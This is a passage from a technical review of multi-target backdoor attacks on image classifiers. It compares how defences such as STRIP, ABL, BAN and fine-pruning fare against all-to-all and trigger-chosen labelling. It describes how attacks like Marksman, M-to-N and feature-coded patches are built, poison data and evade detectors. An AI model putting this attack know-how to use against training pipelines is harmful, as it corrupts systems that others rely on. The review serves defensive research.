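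They also tested the One-to-N attack, which uses a separate trigger for each target. IBD-PSC kept the attack's success below 40% for every number of targets. This suggests the defence does poorly with ten targets mainly because the label depends on the picture's class, and less because there are ten labels.

Liu and colleagues tested STRIP against seven all-to-all attacks on GTSRB. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.393, compared with 0.690 for the same seven triggers with shared labels. A value below 0.5 means that STRIP tended to rank clean signs as more suspicious than triggered ones. The standard deviation across the seven all-to-all attacks was 0.100, so STRIP cannot have scored above 0.64 against any of them. With a shared label, it had scored 0.871 against BadNets.

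STRIP isn't reliable against shared labels either. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs. In a BadNets attack, it then caught every triggered MNIST digit but missed 97.1% of the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, because some clean CIFAR-10 pictures also had very low entropy, which lowered the threshold. In their label-smoothed attack, STRIP missed 99.6% of the triggered digits too, probably because the model scores the target class only slightly above the others and blending easily removes that lead.

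### Predictions that survive only some corruptions

Liu and colleagues' detector, TeCo, uses 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the model's predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

For example, with five corruptions instead of 15, a clean picture might give the levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A triggered picture might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.4, because the trigger withstands some corruptions but not others. TeCo needs only the predicted label and no clean data, but it can require 75 extra predictions per input.

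On GTSRB, TeCo's average area under the curve fell from 0.940 with shared labels to 0.775 with all-to-all labels. The drop was similar across all seven attacks (standard deviation 0.031), and TeCo still did far better than STRIP. One plausible reason for the drop is that an all-to-all prediction changes when a corruption hides either the trigger or the sign. The trigger can't preserve the prediction once the sign is unrecognisable, so fewer predictions survive every severity level (a score of 6). Corruptions that destroy the trigger early still change the prediction at low severity, which preserves part of the signal.

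Liu and colleagues also tested a detector that searches the picture's frequency spectrum for traces of the trigger, without using the model. It scored 0.784 with shared labels and 0.791 with all-to-all labels. The labelling rule can't affect such a detector. The choice of trigger can, and the detector did no better than guessing against WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, even with a shared label.

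The researchers ran the all-to-all test only on GTSRB because they found these attacks too unstable on their other datasets. GTSRB suits the attacker, since models classify about 98% of its signs correctly and the seven attacks succeeded on 86% to 99% of triggered signs. TeCo's score might differ for a backdoor the model has only partly learned. The instability may also be due to the researchers' training settings, since WaNet and LIRA worked well when their inventors tested them with cyclic labels on CIFAR-10.

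### Poisoning rate and defence settings

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the six defences they tested remains effective against attacks with several targets. The defences were ABL, V&B, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network. At a poisoning rate of 5%, each defence cut the shared-label attack's success rate from 97.4% to about 12% or less. Attacks with several targets still succeeded more than 70% of the time in half of the settings tested.

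Results are more mixed at lower poisoning rates. The table shows how often the attack, using the improved mappings described earlier, still succeeded after ABL and V&B.

| Poisoning rate | ABL, two targets | ABL, eight targets | ABL, ten targets | V&B, ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 pictures) | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 56.7% |
| 0.4% (200 pictures) | 51.4% | 19.0% | 22.4% | 85.0% |
| 0.6% (300 pictures) | 77.1% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 84.8% |

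At a 0.2% poisoning rate, ABL cut the attack's success rate to below 4% for every number of targets, with both the usual and the improved mappings. Weak backdoors don't fully explain this, because with five targets and the improved mapping, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time without a defence and 0.8% after ABL. Using 200 poisoned pictures instead of 100 raised the undefended success rate by only ten points, to 83.1%, but raised the rate after ABL to 43.7%.

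Learning speed doesn't explain these results well. A model learns a backdoor with two targets sooner than one with ten, so ABL should do better against two, but it did worse at every rate in the table. It is also unclear why ABL works best at 0.2%, where the model has the fewest examples of each class pair. ABL's modified training might prevent the model from learning a backdoor from so few examples, whether or not the poisoned pictures are among the 500 that ABL isolates. Counting the poisoned pictures among those 500 would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only the loss curves.

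At a 5% poisoning rate, 2,500 pictures are poisoned, so at least 2,000 remain in the data on which ABL continues to train the model. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are meant to screen inputs while a model is in use, but in these experiments the researchers applied the same limit to them, using each to select 1% of the training set for the model to unlearn. The 72.5% success rate after IBD-PSC is therefore not the share of triggered inputs that it would miss when screening inputs to a model in use.

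This limit can't be the whole explanation, because it also applied to the shared-label attack, which all three methods stopped. With a shared label, unlearning a fifth of the poisoned samples may be enough, since they all strengthen the same link between the trigger and one label. But when the attack uses ten class pairs, unlearning some cat images with the trigger might not change how the model labels truck images with the trigger.

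The settings may also have weakened ABL. Wang and colleagues found that the unlearning step in its official code greatly reduced accuracy on unpoisoned data, so they lowered the step's learning rate to 0.0001. A higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. They report only the attack's success for defended models, so their results don't show how much accuracy would have been lost.

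The evidence against V&B is stronger. With the usual cyclic labels and 0.6% poisoning, the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time after V&B, compared with 75.9% for an undefended attack at 0.5%. V&B may have helped the attack, perhaps because it trains the model for longer. Against two targets, V&B worked better as the poisoning rate rose. The attack's success after V&B fell from 66.4% at 0.4% poisoning to 37.5% at 0.6%, and it was 4.6% at 5% with a random mapping. ABL got worse over the same range of low rates, although both defences assume that models learn poisoned samples first. The attacker chooses the poisoning rate, and the victim usually doesn't know it. Against ABL, a two-target attack succeeded about three times in four once the number of poisoned pictures rose from 100 to 300.

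## Removing the backdoor without knowing the target label

A customer who finds a backdoor in a purchased model may not have enough data to train a new one, but a few thousand correctly labeled pictures can be enough to repair the purchased one. Some repair methods first work out which class the trigger leads to. This requires an assumption about how the attacker assigned target labels, and most of these methods assume one shared label. Other methods change the model's neurons or features directly, using only clean pictures and their correct labels, so they don't need to know which target the attacker chose.

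### Repairs that start from a target

Neural Cleanse uses the target class only to find the trigger. Once the search finds a suspiciously small patch, the defender adds it to some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on these and on unaltered pictures. This trains the model to classify a cat with a white square as a cat. The fine-tuning would work equally well if the square had turned cats into deer and deer into dogs, but the search rarely finds the square when the labels are cyclic like this.

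Xiang and colleagues used the same fine-tuning step after running UMD, their detector that searches by class pair. For each pair UMD detected, they added the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures of the source class. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of attacks with two, five, eight and ten class pairs fell to 11.2% or less. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points with two pairs and by 1.8 points, from 93.7% to 91.9%, with all-to-all labels.

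These averages include only attacks that UMD detected, and on CIFAR-10 it identified almost all of the backdoored pairs. On Imagenette, it missed about a third of the pairs in all-to-all attacks. Unlearning the pairs it found might leave the missed ones working, although a good reconstruction of the shared trigger could weaken them too.

A defender who has the training data can also repair a model one target at a time. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents PRAETORIAN, a graph-network defence that recovers and unlearns a trigger for each suspicious label. It located poisoned nodes and triggers with precision and recall above 92% against two multi-target attacks. The paper argues that the same procedure applies to all-to-all attacks, because it doesn't require the number of targets or the mapping from source classes to target labels.

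### Using noise to expose the backdoor

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a repair that does not search for the target label. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures often leaves a backdoor in place because clean pictures don't activate it. BAN activates it by disturbing the network itself.

The defender multiplies the weights of each neuron by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that can differ between neurons. An optimiser chooses these numbers, within a fixed limit, to maximise the model's loss on clean pictures. In a clean model, the mistakes are spread over many classes. In a model with a shared-label backdoor, the easiest way to cause mistakes is to excite the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the model assigns many pictures to the target class even though none contains a trigger.

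To detect a backdoor, BAN also separates the features in the last hidden layer into those that support correct predictions and those that don't. It then classifies clean pictures using only the second group, with the noise applied. For a shared label, the defender checks whether the mistakes are mostly predictions of one class. For all-to-all labels, Xu and colleagues propose checking the predictions for each class separately. BAN doesn't repeat its search for every class, so detection took only 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

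The repair fine-tunes the weights w to reduce

L(f(x; w), y) + 0.5 × L(f(x; w′), y),

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and w′ stands for the weights with the noise added. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second trains the model to give the correct label even when the noise has activated the backdoor. If the noise makes the model classify a cat as a deer and a deer as a dog, the correct labels counteract both mistakes, and the defender doesn't need to know the mapping.

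Xu and colleagues tested this with three triggers: WaNet's slight warp, BppAttack's reduced colours, and the input-aware attack's pattern, which differs for each picture. They fine-tuned for 25 passes over clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that still got the attacker's label, with results for shared labels for comparison.

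| Trigger and labels | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, cyclic | 91.86 | 18.03 | 91.96 | 1.72 | 1.11 |
| WaNet, shared | 99.37 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 4.89 | 0.91 |
| Input-aware, cyclic | 90.62 | 3.72 | 91.20 | 3.72 | 1.13 |
| Input-aware, shared | 97.88 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| BppAttack, cyclic | 84.68 | 1.58 | 83.87 | 2.05 | 1.38 |
| BppAttack, shared | 99.93 | 4.46 | 98.13 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
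| BadNets patch, shared | 99.41 | 87.81 | 99.79 | 13.12 | 1.97 |
| Blended, shared | 100.00 | 99.99 | 39.28 | 100.00 | 4.10 |

BAN reduced the success rates of all three cyclic attacks nearly as far as possible. The repaired models' ordinary mistakes alone would give any particular wrong label to about 0.8% of pictures. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average, but it can fall further on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, repairing a shared-label WaNet model lowered its accuracy from 58.3% to 50.7%.

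FeatureRE looks for a trigger in the network's internal features instead of in pixels, but it handles only one target at a time. Xu and colleagues gave it class 0 as the target, although under the cyclic rule the trigger sends only images from class 9 to class 0. They included FeatureRE to show that a single-target defence fails in this setting. The results for WaNet and the input-aware attack support this, since FeatureRE removed both almost completely when the label was shared. The BppAttack result doesn't, because FeatureRE also failed on that attack with a shared label.

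BTI-DBF doesn't need the target label either. It finds a mask that separates the features needed for correct predictions from the rest, then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the needed features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The generated pictures stand in for triggered ones. This worked on all three cyclic attacks but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. It failed to remove the Blended backdoor even with a shared label, so a method that doesn't need the target class can still fail.

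### How durable these backdoors are

Plain fine-tuning, with the same settings as BAN but no noise, reduced the success rate of the input-aware attack to 3.72% and of BppAttack to 1.58%. A customer who adapted such a model to new data might remove most of the backdoor without knowing it was there. A class-dependent rule is harder to learn, and these results could suggest that fine-tuning also removes it more easily.

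The results for shared labels don't support that explanation. The same fine-tuning also removed the WaNet, input-aware and BppAttack backdoors when the label was shared. WaNet and the input-aware attack were easier to remove with a shared label, while BppAttack was easier to remove with cyclic labels. The patch and the Blended overlay survived with a shared label. The three backdoors that fine-tuning removed therefore seem fragile mainly because of their triggers or the special training procedures that installed them.

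WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack all assume the attacker controls training. An attacker who only supplies data would more likely use a patch or an overlay, but Xu and colleagues' all-to-all experiments include neither.

### Limiting how strongly neurons respond

The mitigation method in *MM-BD* leaves every weight unchanged and puts an upper limit on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs up to 4 on clean images and up to 30 on triggered ones. A limit of 5 would leave the clean images unaffected and remove most of the trigger's effect. The method starts with very high limits and lowers them together, while keeping the class scores for a small set of clean images close to their original values. In a convolutional network, all neurons that share a filter have the same limit.

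No step in this procedure depends on the number of targets. In ten all-to-all models on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7%, and clean accuracy was 89.3%. However, these attacks used a separate patch for each class pair, so the network could learn an unusually strong response to each patch. A single trigger for all ten pairs is a harder test, because it may not require an extreme response from any neuron.

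The method also fails against some shared-label attacks. With 20 clean pictures per class, an attack using a faint chessboard pattern still succeeded on more than 99% of triggered pictures, because the pattern raised the neurons' outputs only slightly above normal. With 500 per class, the attack still succeeded on more than 50%.

The spiking-network study by Li and colleagues used a single trigger. Their repair, which doesn't assume how many target labels there are, reduced the success rate of the all-to-all attack from 63.9% to 16.0%.

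### Why results for fine-pruning disagree

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons reserved for its trigger. The defender therefore runs clean images through the model and removes the neurons that respond least. The full method then fine-tunes the model to restore lost accuracy.

Wang and colleagues used 10,000 clean pictures to remove 20% of the channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter) in the second layer of their CIFAR-10 models. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded with the usual random or cyclic mappings, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

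| Poisoning rate | Two targets | Five targets | Eight targets | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50.4% (24.1) | 30.4% (8.7) | 20.9% (19.4) | 23.1% (11.5) |
| 0.4% | 63.2% (19.9) | 51.0% (18.6) | 37.5% (30.0) | 29.6% (25.4) |
| 0.6% | 55.6% (18.8) | 70.4% (1.7) | 63.8% (6.3) | 44.6% (18.4) |

Their explanation is that the model uses largely the same neurons to recognise a triggered picture's original class as it does to classify clean pictures, so pruning can't remove the backdoor without harming ordinary classification.

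This explanation leaves out that the model also has to detect the white square, which it doesn't need to do for clean pictures. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in their all-to-all digit classifier, and removing such filters should disable the backdoor regardless of how the labels vary. The differences between runs also suggest that some channels matter much more than others. With two targets, the improved mapping and a 0.6% poisoning rate, success averaged 42.5% with a standard deviation of 34.6 points. Pruning seems to have removed the important channels in some models and missed them in others. With a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over five runs has a standard error of about 13 points, so many of the differences between mappings and numbers of targets could be due to chance.

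Fine-pruning can also fail when the label is shared. In *MM-BD*'s tests, it reduced the success rate of a shared-label BadNets attack only from 99.9% to 89.5%, even though the researchers fine-tuned the model after pruning it. They too doubt that a backdoor has neurons reserved for it.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) reports the opposite for a BadNets attack with cyclic labels at a 10% poisoning rate. Fine-pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 74.4% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.3% to 0.5% on GTSRB, without lowering clean accuracy. The results most likely differ because of the fine-tuning that follows pruning, which Wang and colleagues don't list among their settings. The learning rate and length of the fine-tuning probably also matter, since fine-tuning didn't make the method effective in the *MM-BD* tests.

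### Newer repairs tested on all-to-all attacks

The same 2025 paper tested eight other existing repairs on these two cyclic attacks, giving each one clean data equal to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, all eight reduced the attack's success rate to 3.4% or less. On GTSRB, seven of the eight reduced it to 2.5% or less. The paper's own method inserts a small trainable layer near the end of the network to filter out the trigger's features. One version reduced the success rate to 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on GTSRB.

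The exception on GTSRB was Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which uses noise like BAN's to choose which neurons to remove. It left the cyclic attack with a 92.0% success rate. But on CIFAR-10, ANP removed the cyclic attack almost completely and left the shared-label version at 39.1%. It also failed against several other shared-label attacks on GTSRB, so the labelling rule doesn't explain its failures.

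Neural Cleanse did surprisingly well, cutting attack success to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on GTSRB, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected attacks with ten targets. It may have succeeded by accident, since fine-tuning on clean pictures could have removed the backdoor even if the reconstructed trigger was wrong. On four shared-label attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy and attack success were identical before and after the defense, which suggests that it found no outlier and made no repair. The cyclic model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.8%, so Neural Cleanse must have flagged something there.

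The trigger made more difference than the labels did in these experiments. Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the cyclic patch attack on GTSRB, but the Blended attack, which uses a shared label, still worked on 68.5% of triggered pictures.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also found little difference between labelling rules. Its method fine-tunes a model towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. For an attack with input-specific triggers, the success rate after repair was 1.5% with one target and 1.3% with all-to-all labels on GTSRB, and 2.6% and 3.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is hard to interpret because the all-to-all attack succeeded 98.6% of the time before repair, far above the model's clean accuracy of 75.1%, which is usually the ceiling. Either the triggers contained information about the class or the paper counted success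 differently.

### Whether the backdoor is gone

A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered pictures, because it may give them a different wrong label. The Fisher-information paper measured this for shared-label attacks on CIFAR-10. After its repair, 1.9% of pictures with the BadNets trigger still got the attacker's label and 86.8% got the correct one. The remaining 11% got a different wrong label, which is close to the model's error rate on clean pictures.

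An attacker may also be able to restore a backdoor that a repair has only suppressed. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested repaired models against such re-activation attacks. PAM, an existing repair, withstood them for BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack, with some loss of accuracy. It did not reliably withstand them for three other attacks, including one that uses a wave pattern as its trigger. The success rates reported above for all-to-all attacks come from models whose backdoors no one had tried to re-activate.

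## Labels chosen by the trigger

Class-dependent labels allow only one wrong answer for each picture. Trigger-chosen labels remove this limit, because the attacker plants several triggers, each with its own target, and picks one when using the model. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose office doors open by face recognition. A thief who wants to enter several managers' offices needs the system to mistake the same face for a different manager's at each door.

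As with a shared label, the model doesn't need to recognise what a picture shows, so clean accuracy doesn't limit the attack's success rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Marksman attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on a model with 57.5% clean accuracy, whereas LIRA's cyclic attack reached 59%.

The difficulty is that the model has to tell the triggers apart, and the attacker has to divide the poisoned samples among them. With ten targets and a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, each trigger gets only 50 images.

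### Triggers that differ in strength or colour

One-to-N, published in 2020, changes the pixels in a small square in the bottom right corner of a picture, and the size of the change determines the target label. According to Doan and colleagues, the attack's performance limits it to about four targets. Hou and colleagues built their own version because the original code wasn't available, so their settings may differ from the original. With four targets, their version succeeded on 99.6% of triggered MNIST digits, 87.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 76.3% of GTSRB traffic signs.

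Triggers that differ only in strength become harder to tell apart as their number grows. *NoiseAttack* used the noise level to choose the target label on CIFAR-10, and its average success rate fell from 97.2% with one target to 93.2% with two, 91.5% with three and 77.2% with four. The four noise levels had standard deviations of 5, 10, 12 and 15. The model gave a picture another trigger's label 0.8% of the time with two targets and 6.6% of the time with four.

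Models mix up the triggers more often when few training samples are poisoned. In *NoiseAttack*'s tests on pictures of airplanes, with noise levels of 5 and 7.5 and a 1% poisoning rate, the model gave the other trigger's label 26.6% of the time. An attacker can reduce these mix-ups by using noise levels that are further apart at test time than in training. For one model trained with levels 5 and 10, the best levels at test time were 5 and 13.

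The attacker also adds noise to pictures from the other classes and leaves their labels correct, so that the attack affects only one victim class.

Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, used colour instead of strength to select the target label. They hid a few bytes of text in the red, green or blue channel of a digital picture. To do this, they split the channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels, converted the blocks into frequencies, changed some of the values slightly and converted them back. Text in each channel leads to a different target label.

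At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the three triggers succeeded between 93% and 95% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The model can distinguish these triggers easily, but with only three channels, the attack can have at most three targets.

### Pictures hidden inside other pictures

Hou and colleagues' M-to-N attack uses pictures of the target class as triggers. To make a model classify a frog as a truck, the attacker hides a faint greyscale picture of a truck in the picture of the frog. Each of the N target classes has M triggers, any one of which is enough to cause the misclassification, so destroying one trigger doesn't stop the attack. The attacker poisons the data but doesn't control training or know the victim's architecture.

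Three networks are used to produce the poisoned pictures. The first hides the trigger, the second is trained to recover it, and the third is trained to distinguish altered pictures from originals. Training against the third keeps the change faint, while the second ensures that enough of the trigger survives. With four targets on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 11.1% of the time with the first network alone, 99.4% with the first two, and 99.7% with all three.

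With 50 triggers, ten for each of five targets, the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. However, faint triggers are vulnerable to JPEG compression, which reduced the success rate of the four-target version from 99.7% to between 44% and 48%, depending on the quality setting. One-to-N, which uses a visible square, still succeeded 58% to 68% of the time under the same compression.

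### A trigger generator for every class

Marksman's trigger generator is a network g that receives a picture x and a target class c and returns a noise pattern. The triggered picture is

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x),

where no pixel value may change by more than 0.05.

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. At every step, the classifier learns from ordinary pictures with their correct labels and from triggered ones with labels drawn from the wrong classes. The generator's weights change to reduce

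L(f(T(c, x)), c) − β × (size of g(c, x)),

where L is the classifier's loss and β is a constant. The first term rewards patterns that lead the classifier to c. The second rewards larger patterns, within the limit of 0.05 per pixel, so that the trigger spreads over the whole picture. The generator changes only once per pass through the data because training converges very slowly if the triggers change at every step.

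Doan and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker than M-to-N requires, one who trains the model and then delivers it to the victim. For comparison, they also trained models with existing types of trigger, giving each class its own trigger. The table shows success rates at a 10% poisoning rate, averaged over all possible wrong targets.

| Dataset | Separate patches | Separate reflections | Separate warps | Marksman |
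|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8% | 34.1% | 78.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 73.0% | 30.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 37.6% | 80.2% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3% | 13.7% | 37.6% | 99.9% |

The patches did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10, where their success varied from 36% to 74% depending on the target. If the researchers spread the poison evenly, each patch had about 500 pictures, yet Wang and colleagues' white square succeeded 87.8% of the time with only 100. The model probably had trouble telling ten small patches apart. With the poisoning rate raised to 50%, the patches succeeded 99.0% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Marksman reduced clean accuracy by less than one point at either rate.

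Doan and colleagues also tested whether Marksman works when someone else trains the model. They trained a generator with their own classifier, froze the generator, and used it to poison a dataset. They trained new classifiers from scratch on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.1% to 100% of triggered pictures, including when the new classifier had a different architecture. On GTSRB, the range was 99.5% to 99.9%.

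So an attacker who only supplies data can also use Marksman, after training their own classifier. These results don't support Hou and colleagues' claim that Marksman's transfer to other architectures is limited, at least for the two architectures tested.

One possible explanation is that the generator produces adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool even clean models, and often several of them. Doan and colleagues suspect a connection, but the success rate dropped to 0 when they removed the poison from the classifier's training, so the patterns seem to need the backdoor.

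Marksman's triggers only work digitally. The attacker has to add the noise to the image file before the classifier receives it, which rules out a printed sticker on a road sign. Doan and colleagues leave physical versions to future work.

### Triggers that share features

Targeting thousands of classes separately takes too many poisoned samples. A typical shared-label attack needs a few hundred for its one target class, and at that rate, targeting every class in ImageNet-1K would require poisoning more than 10% of the data. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reduced this to about two samples per class by giving similar classes similar triggers, so that learning one trigger helps the model learn others.

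The attacker needs a public image model but no access to the victim's. Making the triggers takes four steps:

1. The attacker runs 25 pictures of each class through the public model and records their features.
2. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, compresses the features to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes.
3. The attacker averages each number over the pictures of a class. If a class's average is above the midpoint of all the classes, the attacker writes 1, and otherwise 0. This gives each class a code of 30 bits.
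4. The code becomes a grid of black and white squares in the top left corner, which covers 3.8% of the picture.

If one of the 30 numbers is high for animals with fur, the codes for huskies, wolves and cats all have a 1 in that position. Training on a poisoned sample labelled "husky" helps the model learn what a white square in that position means, which also helps with wolves. Random patches have no such structure, so the model has to memorise each one.

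Schneider and colleagues compared the two kinds of patch on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, so random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

| Poisoned pictures | Poisoning rate | Patches that encode features | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

Random patches either work almost perfectly or hardly at all. The model learns them only late in training, after about 70 passes through the data, when it starts to memorise individual pictures. A victim can keep the model from learning them by stopping training early. The model learns feature-based patches gradually, so stopping early enough to block them would also make it much less accurate.

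With enough poisoned samples, however, random patches work better than the feature-based attack. That attack's success rate stays below 100% because its 30-bit codes are too short to give every class a distinct one. Longer codes would fix this but require more poisoned samples. Success also varied widely between classes: with 2,000 poisoned pictures, the median class had a success rate of 98%, but at least one class had a rate of 0%.

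To test larger numbers of classes, the researchers poisoned 12,000 pictures in datasets with 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes. Feature-based patches succeeded 99.7%, 91.8% and 47.3% of the time. Random patches worked almost perfectly with 2,000 classes but almost never with 4,000 or 6,000. The largest dataset had 7.8 million pictures, of which 0.15% were poisoned, or two per class.

Schneider and colleagues directly measured how much poisoning some classes increases attack success on others. They poisoned one picture in each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. As they added poison to the 900, success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. It was still 67.7% when they put the additional poison in only 100 other classes. A victim who carefully checks the training pictures for a few sensitive classes therefore gains little protection.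 With random patches, poison in other classes made no difference.

This kind of attack also suits someone who buys expired web addresses from a dataset's list and can't change the labels. The buyer can serve any picture at an address, as long as it carries the trigger for that address's existing label, so addresses from every class are useful. In a shared-label attack with "deer" as the target, only addresses labeled "deer" would help.

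### Ten triggers in one dataset

Several attackers might also poison the same dataset independently. Li, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* with ten existing triggers, including BadNets patches, the Blended overlay and WaNet's warp. Each trigger was applied to a separate tenth of the poisoned pictures. They tested three labelling rules, which they call All2One, All2All and All2Random.

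All2One gives every poisoned picture the same label. All2All applies the same cyclic rule for every trigger, so the label depends on the picture's class and not on the trigger. The formula for All2Random seems to draw a new label for each picture, but the results fit one randomly drawn label per trigger, so the label does depend on the trigger. Several triggers had success rates above 99%, which would be impossible if the model had to predict a new random draw for each picture. The results also can't be explained by counting any wrong answer as a success, because one trigger had a success rate of 0.6% at the lowest poisoning rate, well below the roughly 4% of clean pictures that the models misclassified.

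The table shows the average success rate of the ten triggers on CIFAR-10, over four model architectures.

| Total poisoning rate | Shared label | One label per trigger | Cyclic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 82.9% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| 0.5% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 3.0% |

At low poisoning rates, trigger-chosen labels disadvantage the attacker much less than cyclic ones do. This fits the idea that the model doesn't need to recognise the picture's class when the trigger determines the label.

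The exception at 10% comes from two similar-looking triggers, the BadNets checkerboard and a slightly altered version of it. With a shared label, both succeeded almost every time, but with one label per trigger, their success rates fell to 51.6% and 41.8%. These add up to 93%, as if the model couldn't distinguish the patterns and picked between their labels at random. The other eight triggers averaged 96.3%.

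When Li and colleagues added triggers one after another during training, new ones usually displaced old ones. The success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they added the second trigger and to 2.5% after the third. An attacker who wants several targets would therefore do better to plant all the triggers at once.

### Whether these attacks are harder to detect

Because each trigger acts like a shared-label attack, defences against shared labels may also work here. In Wang and colleagues' tests, IBD-PSC kept One-to-N's success rate below 40%, compared with 12% or less for their shared-label attack. Xiang and colleagues report that a simple extension of UMD easily detects attacks with several triggers.

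Other results are much better for the attacker. Marksman passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets. STRIP measured similar entropy for triggered and clean pictures, and spectral signatures didn't separate 500 triggered pictures from 5,000 clean ones. Hou and colleagues report that M-to-N also passed Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and *NoiseAttack* reports the same for its noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of targets, because Neural Cleanse works only when most classes are normal. As an invented example, suppose a model has ten classes, with trigger sizes of about 20 for targets and about 100 for other classes. With four targets, the smallest trigger has an anomaly index of about 5, well above the cut-off of 2. With five targets, the median lies halfway between the two groups, and the index falls to about 0.7. Marksman makes every class a target.

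UMD has a similar limit. In a ten-class model, each trigger with its own target affects nine of the 90 ordered class pairs, so three targets leave 63 pairs clean, which is enough for comparison. Xiang and colleagues' claim concerns attacks they call N-to-N, the same name Xue and colleagues use for their colour-channel attack.

Li and colleagues tested UMD, Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and a fourth detector on their ten triggers. All four did well when the triggers shared a label, but their scores fell by about 40% with one label per trigger. Ten independent draws from ten classes give six or seven different targets on average, so around 59 of the 90 source-target class pairs would be backdoored. UMD would be comparing suspicious pairs with other backdoored pairs, which could explain why it did badly here and well in Xiang and colleagues' own test.

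The number of targets can't fully explain Neural Cleanse's results, which were mixed even with three targets. On CIFAR-10, it gave the colour-channel model an anomaly index of 1.65 and passed it. On a ten-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet, it flagged two of the three targets and one other class. Xue and colleagues still call the attack robust, since the reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real ones and the attacker could use the third target. But a customer who rejects any flagged model would have rejected the Tiny-ImageNet one.

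The kind of trigger probably matters more than the labelling rule in several of these tests. STRIP blends other pictures into the input, which can easily obscure Marksman's faint noise under any labelling rule. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, WaNet and the input-aware attack also passed Neural Cleanse and STRIP, although each used one shared label. An invisible trigger is therefore enough to explain many of the successes that researchers attribute to their multi-target attacks.

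Schneider and colleagues' results for visible patches support this. STRIP's area under the ROC curve was 0.879 for these patches, close to the 0.871 that Liu and colleagues measured for a shared-label BadNets patch on traffic signs. It fell to 0.687 for a faint overlay that encoded the same features. A defender willing to reject 10% of clean pictures would still miss 39% of pictures with a patch and 68% of pictures with an overlay.

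Doan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that their tests don't properly evaluate Marksman, because none of the defences was designed for such an attack.

### Removing several triggers

Trigger-chosen labels also made backdoors harder to remove in Li and colleagues' tests. They gave each repair method 500 clean pictures and measured the ten triggers' average success rate afterwards. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

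| Repair | Shared label | Cyclic labels | One label per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |

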